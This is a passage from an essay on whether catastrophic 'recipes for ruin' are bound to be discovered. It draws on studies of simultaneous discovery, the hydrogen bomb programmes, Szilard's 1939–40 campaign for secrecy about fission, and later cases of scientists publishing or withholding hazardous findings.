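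The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in the 1980s, however, that news of a discovery prevents others from making it, so the lists contain fewer independent repeat discoveries than they would if scientists didn't communicate. The chance that someone else would have made a given discovery may therefore be higher than the lists suggest.

There might also be more than one recipe. The averages in a Poisson model add up, so if there were 100 recipes, each with an average of 0.03 finders in a century, the total would be three, and the chance that someone would find at least one of them would be 95 per cent, though any particular recipe would probably remain unknown. Nobody knows whether recipes are plentiful, but the case for inevitability is much stronger if they are.

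### How often scientists duplicate each other now

Modern databases let researchers count how often teams independently make the same discovery, instead of collecting anecdotes. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists upload each finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally hides it for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see another's. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent.

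Scientists overestimate both how often they lose races to publish and how much losing hurts them. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but the rate in the archive is 3 per cent. The scientists also expected the losing team's paper to get 59 per cent fewer citations, but it gets 21 per cent fewer.

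*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) searched the life sciences for simultaneous discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side, which suggests that the two papers share credit for one finding. It found 10,927 pairs. The biomedical database he searched holds 29.3 million papers, but the method only works for papers with enough citations and with citing articles whose full text is available, so the count is a poor guide to how rare simultaneous discoveries are.

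*How common is independent discovery?*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy in New Things Under the Sun, covers these studies and older ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5 per cent. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first involved about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

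Clancy asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. For an important idea, he assumes a yearly chance of 10 per cent, which lowers the chance that it remains unpublished after 20 years to 12 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the length of the race. The 3 per cent that Hill and Stein measured covers only the few months between submission and publication. If those months average four, and the risk is constant, a structure has a nearly 9 per cent chance of being solved each year, and only 16 per cent would stay unsolved for 20 years. Structural biology is an unusually favourable case, though, because researchers know which proteins exist and what a solution would look like, whereas most discoveries don't start from a known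 list of questions.

Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the most scientific potential also attract the most competitors. In their data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main line of scientific progress is robust, and that the discoveries most easily missed are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards.

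That result weakens the view that a recipe for ruin is bound to turn up. Its importance would be obvious once someone found it, but few people would be looking for it. A university scientist would gain little by searching for an easy way to destroy civilization. Weapons laboratories have more reason to look, but a government usually wants weapons that its enemies can't easily copy. Someone researching something else is therefore the most likely to find it.

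Whether scientists would find the recipe depends a lot on whether it is closely related to something useful. Nielsen thinks that in biology it often will be. He argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can be used for both good and bad ends, and that people who learn to control a biological system to improve an outcome can very often use the same control to worsen it. Thousands of people earn a living acquiring that kind of understanding for medicine. Far fewer would be working on anything close to a recipe in a neglected area of chemistry.

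Wars have also provided rough experiments by cutting research communities off from one another. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of the First World War, when the share of citations to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85 per cent and the titles of the two sides' papers grew steadily less alike. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on a type of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. These communities were large and able, and they shared the same mathematics, but they made discoveries in a different order. This is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, which sets no deadline, but it is harder to reconcile with predictions that a discovery will come within a few decades.

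### Too many possibilities, and harder ones

Nielsen rejects the idea that technology follows a nearly fixed path. He allows that early inventions might have followed one, but says the number of possible designs later grows exponentially, so almost all possible technologies will never exist "no matter how long and aggressively we explore".

Simple arithmetic supports his argument. If a procedure has ten steps and each step has 100 options, there are 10²⁰ possible procedures. A million researchers who each tested 1,000 a year would need 100 billion years to try them all. With three steps instead of ten, they would finish in less than a day. So although Bostrom's box of sand has a finite volume, it can still be far too large to fill.

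Bostrom's wording already contains a good reply. Almost all possible aeroplanes will never exist either, but people can fly. If many designs provide the same capability, inventors need to find only one, and like the chemist looking for Ice-9, they don't have to try every possibility. Nielsen's argument therefore works well against the claim that people will find every recipe, but much less well against the claim that they will find one.

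A recipe for ruin is simple to follow by definition, but it can still be very hard to discover, so it may lie outside the small, well-searched part of the space. Somebody may need decades of advanced work to learn which three steps matter. The short search in the example above also assumes that researchers already know which 100 options to try at each step and would recognize a success. Nielsen doesn't take much comfort from the size of the space, since he thinks it very likely that superintelligent systems would find such recipes.

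The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb offered a different reason for doubt in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the number of researchers in various industries with the progress those researchers made. Doubling the density of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that the research effort needed to keep growth steady doubles about every 13 years.

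If dangerous discoveries followed the same pattern, human scientists might never make them. Suppose that people have a 1 per cent chance of finding a recipe this year. If that chance stays constant, they are almost certain to find it within a thousand years. If it halves every 13 years because research effort stops growing, the chance that they find it is less than 18 per cent, however long they search. Research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep the chance constant, and human effort can't do that for ever because population growth is slowing in most of the world.

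However, I don't think Bloom and his colleagues' result is such strong evidence that discovery is slowing. They measured growth, and a discovery can be scientifically important without making anyone richer. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort et al., 2025) raises a related objection. It followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. Growth had weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms take them out for legal and commercial reasons too, but the finding makes slow growth weaker evidence of slowing discovery.

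An average over the economy can also hide fields with the opposite trend. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later. Researchers can now ask questions that nobody could afford to ask before. Bostrom was describing this process when he wrote that better instruments would open up neglected routes. For biology, where recipes for ruin seem most likely, the fall in sequencing costs is more relevant than the price of progress in computer chips.

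### Five states and the hydrogen bomb

Staged thermonuclear weapons, the main type of hydrogen bomb, are a natural test of whether such discoveries are inevitable. They were very hard to invent and the governments that had them kept the designs secret, yet five states obtained them within 16 years.

| State | First fission test | First successful full-scale staged thermonuclear test | Years between |
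|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

This record avoids one fault of the lists of multiples, which include only successes, because we know roughly which governments tried to build thermonuclear weapons. Every state that had openly tested a fission bomb by 1968 also had a staged thermonuclear weapon by the end of that year.

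But these were not five independent discoveries. The Soviet programme has the best claim to being independent of the American one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on early American ideas about hydrogen bombs, but he could not have passed on the approach that worked, because Britain arrested him in 1950 and American scientists found it only in 1951. Soviet scientists did know from the American test of 1952 that a thermonuclear explosion was possible, and historians still disagree about how much else they learned from American work.

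The other three had more help. British scientists had worked on the wartime American atomic bomb, and they knew before they succeeded that two other countries had already built a hydrogen bomb. China received Soviet help with its nuclear programme until about 1960, although it seems to have developed the hydrogen bomb largely by itself. According to later French accounts, France's scientists learned from a British official's hint in 1967 which of their own ideas was right.

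Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal. It persuades a government to keep funding the work, and it lets scientists infer that their failures come from their approach rather than from the goal being impossible. It doesn't guarantee speed. France tested its first fission bomb more than seven years after the American thermonuclear test of 1952, yet it took longer than the United States to get from a fission bomb to a thermonuclear one. Still, I would count the five programmes as perhaps two discoveries, and the Soviet one was not wholly independent.

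Two discoveries within about three years is still decent evidence that this invention didn't depend on one lucky person. Physicists had also come to fission quickly and from several directions, in a field that was already crowded. But the two discoveries are weak evidence about recipes for ruin, because all five governments knew what they wanted and could spend heavily on finding it, while nobody searching for a recipe for ruin would know what to look for or whether there was anything to find.

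### Eventually, or this century?

The chance of a discovery depends heavily on the period considered, which people who call a discovery inevitable often leave out. Suppose the chance of finding a recipe is a constant 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance that somebody finds it is then 7 per cent by 2100 and 63 per cent within a thousand years. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance is 53 per cent by 2100, and discovery within a thousand years is practically certain. The invented figure used earlier, a 50 per cent chance over 200 years, works out at 23 per cent by 2100.

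Scientists will therefore find such a discovery eventually if research continues and the yearly chance of finding it doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly. Even a few people working in roughly the right area will be enough, given enough centuries. The main things that could prevent it are a long stagnation in research and a recipe so well hidden that no amount of progress brings people close to it.

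For scientists to find a recipe for mass destruction this century, many of them would have to be working near it. That could well happen if the recipe lies close to the main lines of research in medicine and biotechnology, and I would not be surprised if human scientists found such a recipe by 2100 without superintelligence. But if the recipe requires an odd combination of steps in a field where few people work, the studies of duplicated research suggest that it could easily stay unknown for the rest of the century.

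## What did physicists do when they found nuclear fission?

Nuclear fission is the best historical test of whether scientists publish a discovery that they know could lead to a weapon of mass destruction. Leo Szilard saw the danger years before the discovery and repeatedly tried to keep the work secret. The participants also kept their letters and cables, which *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses to reconstruct what they did almost day by day.

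### A patent on a reaction nobody had found

When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew of a nuclear process that could sustain one. He needed an element that would absorb one neutron and release two. In the spring of 1934 he began applying for British patents on the idea. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the only way to keep a patent secret was to assign it to the government. The War Office turned him down. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, after he had warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The patent stayed secret until 1949.

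Szilard's patent contained little worth hiding. The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. Most of the reactions in it relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable in 1934 to dismiss Szilard as something of a crank.

It isn't clear why Szilard took out the patent. He said he wanted secrecy, but in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard was hoping to interest the British military. Grace was working on a long study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes her study, doesn't settle his motive and adds that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor got the military's attention.

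In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that most people would think it premature to act until it was too late. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the form he then had in mind. They also thought secrecy was contrary to science, and some suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

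### How Fermi missed fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium nuclei without noticing. They were bombarding one element after another with neutrons, and uranium produced radioactive substances that matched none of the known elements from lead upwards, so they suggested that they had made new elements heavier than uranium, including element 93. That September the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in print that Fermi had not ruled out elements lighter than lead, and that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces.

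Noddack didn't test her suggestion, and neither did anyone else. A disputed claim to have found another element had damaged her reputation. But physicists also had a scientific reason to ignore her, since every nuclear reaction they knew of removed only a particle or two from the nucleus. In a later experiment the Rome group covered their uranium with thin foil to block its natural radiation, and the foil also stopped the fragments that would have revealed fission. Fermi received the Nobel Prize in December 1938, partly for the supposed new elements, about a week before two chemists in Berlin found evidence that he had actually split uranium nuclei.

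Physicists therefore missed fission for more than four years, even though the field was busy and the right answer had been published. Evidently, discoveries aren't always made as soon as the tools for them exist. But four years is a short delay, and Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savitch in Paris came very close to finding fission in 1938.

### January 1939

The Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had bombarded uranium and found barium in it, an element little more than half as heavy. Hahn wrote to his long-standing colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Germany that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two. The journal *Naturwissenschaften* published Hahn and Strassmann's paper on 6 January 1939.

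On 21 December, Szilard had written to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. On 26 January, he sent a telegram to cancel the letter.

By then Niels Bohr had brought the news to America. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington demonstrated fission as Bohr and Fermi watched, shortly after physicists at a conference there heard of it. Other laboratories repeated the experiment within weeks, and physicists published about a hundred papers on fission by the end of the year.

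Nobody seems to have suggested holding back the discovery. Hahn and Strassmann had published it before anyone outside a small circle knew about fission, and they worked in Berlin, so scientists in Germany, the country Szilard feared most, had the news first. He could hope to hide only the answer to the next question, whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. If it released enough, a chain reaction was possible.

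### Szilard's campaign for silence

Szilard and Fermi were both now in New York. Fermi had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife. Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that the work should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked him to explain, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, meaning about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it is your chance of dying of pneumonia. Szilard later wrote that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

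On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the nuclear physicists in Paris. He explained that neutrons from fission might make bombs possible, and said he might send a cable if his colleagues agreed to stop publishing. He then borrowed $2,000 to rent some radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University. Fermi's team found them with a different experiment. On 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, both teams sent their papers to the *Physical Review*.

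A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi about whether to let the journal print the papers. Fermi believed that open publication was basic to the morality of science, but he accepted that he was outvoted and arranged a delay. Then they learned that Joliot's team had just reported the neutrons in *Nature*.

Fermi thought there was no longer anything to hide. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, since they would be reading his results while he could not read theirs. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

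While Pegram thought about it, Szilard's friends began recruiting other physicists. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so they could later prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

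A surprising number of people agreed:

- Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two leading British physicists, promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.
- Bohr doubted that a bomb was possible or that secrecy would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold its results back.
- The Carnegie group in Washington, which had been studying neutrons from uranium, promised to withhold future papers.
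- John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, joined the scheme. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

By early April the plan lacked little except the French.

### Why Joliot published

Joliot's team had published its first paper partly because nobody had given them a firm reason not to. "We simply published," recalled Lew Kowarski, the third member of the team. In his letter, Szilard had said only that a cable might follow, and none came for weeks. Fermi had written to Joliot that he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, and had not mentioned secrecy.

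By the time Weisskopf's cable arrived, the French team were as alarmed about Hitler as he was, and they discussed the cable at length. Weart gives several reasons for their refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. The team also didn't believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than bombs. People then thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium. Finally, the team thought that papers passed around four countries would soon reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

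Joliot's team was right about how hard such a bomb would be and that it had a competitor, though apparently only one, Columbia. But it also relied on a mistake about the Carnegie group's work. Around 5 April the team cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported that work. The neutrons the Carnegie group had found appeared seconds after fission, as a by-product that could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard replied immediately to explain this, and Joliot answered that he favoured publishing now. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal published it on 22 April.

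Pegram had meanwhile decided to publish, and he had also been misled. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they were leaking. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep them secret.

Weart thinks that the pact came "within an inch of success". It failed partly through misunderstandings that a few telephone calls might have resolved. But it also needed everyone to agree. If ten laboratories each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, and decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is only 35 per cent. Real laboratories watch one another, which can make silence more or less likely. The French would have found the pact more believable if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Once the French had published, the Americans no longer saw any point in keeping quiet.

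The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson warned the government and began experiments, and in Germany two groups of scientists wrote separately to the authorities. MIRI probably overstates the paper's effect when it says that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Fission and the release of neutrons were already public, and a good German laboratory could have counted the neutrons itself, so withholding the French paper might have gained only months.

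The paper also helped Szilard's side. Wellerstein told Grace that the turning point for the American bomb came in 1941, when a British committee chaired by Thomson concluded that the United States could build one.

### Censorship by physicists

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In November 1940 Blackett sent the Royal Society four fission papers that were too secret to print, and admitted he had forgotten about them for some months, according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007).

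Physicists in the neutral United States still published freely. A letter that Einstein signed for Szilard had led President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but the committee did nothing about secrecy. When Szilard raised the matter at a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Physicists had begun to withhold their results. In February Szilard had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on why a reactor should work and asked the editor not to print it yet. He was also using the paper to put pressure on the government, and Einstein warned the government that it would appear unless somebody stopped it. Szilard then persuaded one of Fermi's students to hold back a doctoral thesis. When he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard.

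Weart thinks the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists measured the same quantity wrongly and chose a much scarcer material for their reactor. MIRI accepts that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but notes that the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unwittingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

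A few weeks later, on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had found the real element 93, neptunium, the first step in the process Turner had predicted. They had seen no connection between their work and fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication. But authors can censor only what they recognize as dangerous, and anyone who warns them has to reveal part of the secret. Szilard faces the same difficulty in the easy nukes story.

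Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already started work on a better system. In early June he got himself appointed to lead a group on uranium publications within the National Research Council, a body run by scientists. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee reviewed the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones for publication, and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Authors would get the credit later, with the original date on the paper. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. But France was falling, and he now felt they were "essentially on a war basis".

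The censorship was complete within weeks, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the letters' details stayed unpublished until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

| Finding | Date | What the scientists did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann published it within weeks |
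| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Joliot's team published at once, and Columbia a month later |
| Each fission releases several neutrons | April 1939 | Joliot's team published it against Szilard's wishes |
| A reactor should work | February 1940 | Szilard withheld his paper |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons | Spring 1940 | Fermi withheld it at Pegram's request |
| An atomic bomb is practicable | Spring 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told only the British government |
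| A reactor could produce a new fissionable element | May 1940 | Turner withheld his paper |
| Element 93 exists | June 1940 | McMillan and Abelson published it |
| Plutonium exists | Winter 1940–41 | Seaborg's group wrote it up but waited until after the war |

In the about 17 months between Hahn and Strassmann's paper and Breit's system, physicists published everything needed to see that a chain reaction was possible, but withheld most of what would have helped someone achieve one. Publication was such a strong default that only the fall of France changed it. In *Restricted Data*, his history of American nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein (2021) calls the secrecy that followed "very nearly unprecedented".

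### What the missing papers revealed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. They announced this in the *Physical Review* and got no response. Two years later Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that some recent foreign journals no longer carried papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the work had become secret because the West was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

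A small calculation shows why the silence was such a good clue. Suppose that Flerov had started out thinking there was a 20 per cent chance of a secret American programme. With a programme, the papers would almost certainly stop, say with a probability of 95 per cent. Without one, they might stop anyway because physicists had moved to other war work, say with a probability of 10 per cent. The chance of a programme, given the silence, is then

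0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.70

or 70 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on how unlikely the silence would otherwise be, and a field that had recently produced a hundred papers in a year was unlikely to go quiet by itself. If nobody had ever published on fission, an absence of papers would have told Flerov nothing. Scientists who want to hide a discovery therefore do best to say nothing from the start, before anyone knows that there is a subject.

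Flerov's letter probably made less difference than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British work since 1941. But Igor Golovin, who worked under the head of the Soviet project, also said that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the passage from a book by Herbert York. German scientists had the same clue as the Soviets but did not draw that conclusion. When the British told a group of captured German physicists about Hiroshima, some at first refused to believe it.

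The earlier, open papers had already revealed a lot. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov's letter, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* proposed work on the military use of atomic energy. Maslov based his case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a history of the atomic bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was devoted to secrecy, had commissioned it more than a year earlier from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the bomb. The report explained the physics, the main ways of producing bomb material and the organization of the work. It included little about the engineering and almost nothing about the bomb itself.

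Smyth's stated reason was that citizens had to decide what to do about atomic energy and needed information to decide wisely. Groves had the more practical aim of protecting the remaining secrets. Thousands of scientists were about to go home and start talking, and reporters would question them. An official account would show everyone what they could discuss, and in his foreword Groves warned of severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

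Officials also believed that the report gave away little that mattered. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb works. In September Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organizer of wartime science, wrote to President Truman that the secret lay mainly in the details of construction and manufacture. In the letter, which Wellerstein quoted to Grace, Bush added that the country could not hide scientific knowledge from Russia without hiding it from most American scientists too.

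Other people could still build on what the government had released in Smyth's report. *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how physicists in Pennsylvania used the report as the starting point for seminars and extrapolated from it to dangerous topics wherever they knew enough. By early 1946 they had turned their notes into a book manuscript. Soviet publishers brought out a translation of the report that year.

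### Why 1939 may be a poor guide

Ord (2022) recommends the making of the atomic bomb as a case study for people working on new technologies, because so little is known about how those technologies will develop. Fission is a useful precedent for how scientists behave, but unlike a recipe for ruin, Joliot's paper did not give its readers the means to build a bomb. The worst he could reasonably expect was that a hostile government would start an expensive project a little sooner, and he weighed that against cheap energy, scientific credit and his principles. A physicist who found that anyone could destroy a city with household materials would have far more reason to keep quiet. But a single leak of such a recipe could be enough for disaster, whereas Joliot's publication left governments years to respond.

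Szilard also had unusually good conditions for a campaign. He knew most of the physicists who mattered and could reach the others through people he knew. One American editor handled nearly all the important papers. Hitler was an obvious enemy, and many of the physicists had fled from him. A biologist who tried a similar campaign today would have to persuade far more laboratories, and would also have to deal with websites where authors post papers before any editor has seen them. She might not have a particular enemy to warn about.

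Other changes since 1939 make restraint easier. Szilard had to improvise his scheme, and the American government declined to help. Governments now have laws and agencies for keeping research secret, and scientists know from the history of the bomb that a discovery in basic physics can become a weapon within seven years.

Even if conditions had stayed the same, one case would prove little. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea how often scientists publish such discoveries, then learns of one they published, should put the chance of publication next time at two in three. Fission may also be unrepresentative, because it is famous for leading to a bomb, and historians cannot count any comparable discovery that a few scientists kept to themselves.

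## Which dangerous findings have scientists published or withheld since 1945?

Scientists outside secret programmes have faced much the same choice as Szilard and Joliot several times since the war. The table lists some of the best-documented cases. A few of the claims turned out to be wrong, but the scientists believed them when they decided whether to publish, so these cases are still evidence of how scientists behave.

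| Year | Field | Finding or claim | What the authors knew of the danger | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Physics | The cobalt bomb, a hydrogen bomb meant to spread lasting fallout | Szilard thought a small number could make the world uninhabitable | He publicized the idea as a warning | No state has built one, as far as anyone knows |
| 1974 | Physics | A very simple atomic bomb | The weapons designer Ted Taylor thought it too simple to describe | He kept the design back but said that it existed | At least two people worked out designs of their own |
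| 1989 | Physics | Cold fusion | The authors warned of possible "ignition" | They announced it at a press conference | Other laboratories could not confirm it |
| 1999 | Physics | Energy release from a hafnium isomer | The possible use in weapons was obvious | They published it in a journal | Other laboratories could not confirm it |
| 2001 | Biology | A mousepox virus that killed resistant mice | They feared that someone might alter a human virus in the same way | They published it | No known misuse |
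| 2005 | Biology | The full sequence of the 1918 influenza virus | The virus had killed tens of millions of people | They published it with a government board's approval | No known misuse |
| 2011–12 | Biology | Bird flu that spreads between ferrets | They knew that such a virus might start a pandemic | They published it in full after a delay | No known misuse, but stricter American rules |
| 2013 | Biology | An apparently new botulinum toxin | They thought that no antitoxin worked against it | They published the discovery and withheld the sequence | An existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence is now public |
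| 2017 | Physics | Fusion of heavy quarks | One author was scared at first | They published it after ruling out a weapon | Harmless |
| 2018 | Biology | Synthesis of the horsepox virus | They knew that it had implications for smallpox | They published it after two journals declined | No known misuse |
| 2024 | Biology | The danger of mirror bacteria | They thought the harm could be catastrophic | They published a warning and gave up their own work | The restraint has held so far |

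These cases involve different kinds of information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom distinguished data that a reader could use directly, such as a virus's genetic sequence, from the bare idea that something is possible. He also described attention hazards, where pointing out facts that are already available causes harm.

Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* that Taylor told the writer John McPhee he knew of a method for building a bomb but would not describe it because it was too simple. McPhee printed the remark in a book, and even without the details, it prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because bomb material is so hard to get.

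To avoid an attention hazard, Nielsen cut a section on particular viruses from his talk when he published it as the essay *Which Future?*. Everything in the section was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect the details in one place. He also worries that several findings, each only moderately concerning, could combine into something much worse. A team that checks only whether its own paper is safe will easily miss that risk.

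### Cold fusion, hafnium and quarks

Cold fusion comes closer than any other real case to Bostrom's easy nukes story. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus. In their paper they reported that an early version had destroyed itself and part of the fume cupboard around it. If they were right, they had found a cheap way to release nuclear energy, and they could not know how much energy others might learn to release with it.

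They hurried because Steven Jones at nearby Brigham Young University was about to report related work and the University of Utah wanted patents. The two groups had agreed to submit their papers together on 24 March, but Utah held its press conference the day before. Within days, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. In November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of fusion.

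Fleischmann and Pons thought they had found a source of power, so their haste to announce it is poor evidence of what they would have done with something they knew was a weapon. But discoverers often can't tell whether they have found a power source or a weapon. If the effect had been real and someone had later found a way to make it explosive, people everywhere would already have known how to start.

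The hafnium claim had a more obvious military use. An isomer is a nucleus that holds extra energy, and one hafnium isomer stores roughly 300,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. It normally releases this energy over decades. In January 1999 a group led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported in *Physical Review Letters* that X-rays from a dental machine made it do so slightly faster. If someone could make it release all the energy at once, it would be a powerful explosive that needed no chain reaction. The Pentagon paid for further research. Scientists from three American national laboratories looked for the effect with a far more intense X-ray source and did not find it.

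The physicists Marek Karliner and Jonathan Rosner were more careful in 2017. They had calculated that two bottom quarks, heavy relatives of the quarks in ordinary matter, would release about eight times as much energy when they fused as the main reaction in a hydrogen bomb. In Live Science's *The Subatomic Discovery That Physicists Considered Keeping Secret*, Karliner says he was scared when he realized this. But bottom quarks last only about a trillionth of a second, so nobody can stockpile them, and one fusion can't set off another. Before publishing, Karliner and Rosner privately asked colleagues to check that conclusion. Karliner said he would have kept the result to himself if he had suspected any military use.

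He may well have meant it, but he never had to act on it. Withholding the calculation might not have achieved much, because it used a recent public measurement from the Large Hadron Collider and other theorists could have done it.

### Four viruses and a toxin

In 2001 a group in Canberra led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed many mice expected to resist it, including vaccinated ones. They had been trying to make a contraceptive for mice, a serious pest in Australia. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Jackson and Ramshaw consulted the Australian defence department and then published, partly as a warning.

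Two other Australian virologists soon argued that anyone who knew the earlier literature could have predicted the result. If they were right, withholding it would have kept less secret than it seemed. Still, Jackson and Ramshaw had not predicted it, and many more people learned of this line of research because of the uproar.

Four years later, scientists finished sequencing the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and others reported that they had reconstructed the live virus. Shortly before publication, the US health department consulted its new biosecurity advisory board, which approved. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it, unless the government had classified it. Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil called publishing the sequence extremely foolish. Supporters replied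 that the sequence would help people recognize the next dangerous strain.

The same board did try to keep details out of print in December 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. Both journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full versions only to those who needed them.

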